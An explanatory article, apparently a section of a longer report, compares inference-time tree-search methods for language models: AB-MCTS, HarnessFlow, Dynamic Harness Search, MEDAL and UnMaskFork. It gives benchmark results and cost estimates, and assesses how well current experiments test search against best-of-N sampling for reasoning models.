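Searching over whole answers suits reasoning models because it doesn't require evaluating an unfinished chain of thought. The model tries approaches and checks them as it reasons, and the search selects which finished answer to improve.

One such method is AB-MCTS, which Misaki and colleagues developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI. It chooses between writing a new answer and revising an old one. Each answer gets a score, such as the share of public tests it passes, so the search needs no rollouts. For a revision, the model also sees the earlier answer and feedback such as the tests it failed.

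A new attempt has no score yet, so the program has to estimate how good it is likely to be. In one version of AB-MCTS, the score r of an answer in branch j follows the model

r = α_j + noise, where α_j = μ + a random difference for the branch

Here μ is the average quality of all branches and α_j is the quality of branch j, which includes an answer and all its revisions. The program estimates these quantities from the scores so far, then draws a score for each option and chooses the option with the highest draw.

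For example, suppose μ is 0.5, branch qualities have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The program starts a new branch about 35 percent of the time if four answers in the only existing branch average 0.6, and about 7 percent of the time if they average 0.9. Because the choice is random, the program can make several choices in parallel without always picking the same branch.

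The table shows the percentage of problems solved with up to 128 answers per problem. In ARC-AGI, the model has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and write a program that applies it.

| Problems and model | Independent samples | Standard tree search | AB-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 37.8 | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| CodeContests, GPT-4o | 37.9 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
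| CodeContests, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | 15.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 16.0 |

AB-MCTS scored one to three points higher than independent sampling on the programming problems and two to three points lower on ARC-AGI. When Misaki and colleagues raised the limit to 512 answers on ARC-AGI with DeepSeek-V3, independent sampling levelled off and AB-MCTS overtook it.

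GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are not reasoning models, but Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a test of AB-MCTS with three reasoning models from 2025: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a later version of DeepSeek-R1. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, the search could choose between the models and favoured those whose earlier answers had scored well. According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, independent samples from one model solved 23 percent of the tasks, AB-MCTS solved 27.5 percent, and AB-MCTS with all three models solved more than 30 percent.

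These figures measure coverage. The budget was the number of calls to a model, but a call that revises an old answer also has to process that answer and its feedback. Using three models helped partly because they have different strengths, and independent sampling from all three could also have benefited from that.

### Searching over agent programs

*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over harnesses. A harness is the program around a language model that controls what the model sees, runs its tools and determines when the task is finished. Each node is a complete harness with a score on a set of validation tasks. To create a branch, a coding agent reads the code and records of earlier attempts and writes a revised harness.

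The search first shortlists the five harnesses with the highest scores. It then chooses among them, giving 65 percent of the weight to high scores and 35 percent to having few direct revisions. The revision weighting alone would make a harness with no revisions four times as likely to be chosen as one with three. Unlike ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, HarnessFlow runs no rollouts and does not average scores up the tree, so each harness keeps its own score.

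Hong and colleagues allowed 15 harness revisions on each of six benchmarks, which cover customer service, everyday apps, online shopping, web research and two kinds of programming. The harnesses used GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, at medium reasoning effort. On separate test tasks, the average score rose from 58.59 percent with the starting harnesses to 69.48 percent. Codex, the best of the hand-built harnesses, averaged 64.82 percent, and Meta-Harness, which also made 15 revisions but kept no search tree, averaged 65.53 percent.

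The selection rule seems to matter. On three of the benchmarks, the combined rule averaged 79.33 percent, compared with 73.93 percent when choosing by score alone and 73.65 percent when choosing by the number of revisions alone. Meta-Harness averaged 73.39 percent on the same three, so the tree gave almost no advantage without the combined rule. Each benchmark score comes from five runs of the finished harness, not five searches, so the runs don't show how much the result of a search depends on luck.

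Picking the harness with the highest validation score also makes the improvement look larger than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the validation score rose by 11.6 points and the test score by 8.3. Hong and colleagues repeated the search on three benchmarks with the stronger GPT-5.4, and the search's lead over Meta-Harness was only 1.9 points.

The finished harnesses cost about 10 cents per task, and the hand-built ones cost two to three times as much. These figures exclude the search. Testing the starting harness and 15 revisions five times each on about 100 tasks takes about 8,000 attempts, or about $800 per benchmark at 10 cents each, plus the cost of the coding agent. The savings would cover the cost of testing after roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tasks.

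*Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) builds a new harness for every query instead. A trained model predicts how well each partial design would work, so the tree search can compare designs without running them. The search was as accurate as building the harness greedily, and its harnesses had about 30 percent lower token costs. The search's visit counts also serve as training targets for the model that proposes designs. DeepSeek found this kind of learning from search difficult with text.

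### Text that doesn't grow from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in any order. At each step, it predicts a token for every masked position and usually keeps the predictions with the highest confidence. In the models described here, a token stays fixed once placed, so an early mistake can still make the rest of the text wrong.

The tree is even wider for a diffusion language model than for one that writes left to right, because the search can choose both a position and a token. With 200 masked positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 20 million possible first moves. MEDAL, the method in *Diffusion Language Model Inference with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Huang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2025), keeps only a few. It ranks moves by the token's probability, and lowers the score if the model is uncertain about the position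 or if the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely. Like other forms of top-k pruning, this can remove correct answers.

The reward is the fraction by which a choice reduces the total entropy, or uncertainty, of the remaining positions, so a fall from 20 to 15 gives a reward of 0.25. The search runs only at the start of generation, and the model then fills in the rest by confidence. With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, MEDAL improved on other decoding methods by up to 22.0 percent, though the gains diminished as the search grew. MEDAL also uses a prompt that splits the task into smaller parts, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the search.

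MEDAL's reward needs no outside scorer, but it measures confidence instead of correctness. A wrong answer that makes the rest of the text predictable can earn a high reward. Huang and colleagues prove that their search can reduce an upper bound on the error caused by filling several positions independently. However, a text without that error can still give the wrong answer.

*UnMaskFork* (2026) makes the tree much smaller. Its nodes are texts at fixed stages, from 90 percent masked down to 20 percent, and each branch is a way of running the model until the next stage. With three options at each of seven stages, there would be only 2,187 paths. The branches are deterministic, so the search can store rollouts and reuse them when it expands the tree. The paper measures compute in runs of the model, which makes the method easier to compare with others that use the same amount.

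### How close the direct tests come

The question calls for a comparison between best-of-N sampling and a search over partial texts, with the same current reasoning model and the same total cost. Several experiments meet some of these conditions:

- Xu and colleagues matched the computation, but compared tree search with majority voting and used 2025 models with at most 14 billion parameters.
- Miyamoto and colleagues matched the number of tokens, but ran Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode off.
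- Albinhassan and colleagues compared o4-mini with older models that used SEM-CTRL, but did not add the search to o4-mini itself.
- Sakana AI used reasoning models, but searched over whole answers and counted calls.
- Hong and colleagues used 2026 reasoning models and gave both search methods 15 revisions, but searched over programs.

The last two experiments suggest that a reasoning model can still benefit from search over finished answers or over the program around the model. None of the five experiments shows whether searching within the chain of thought would be worth the compute for a 2026 model.
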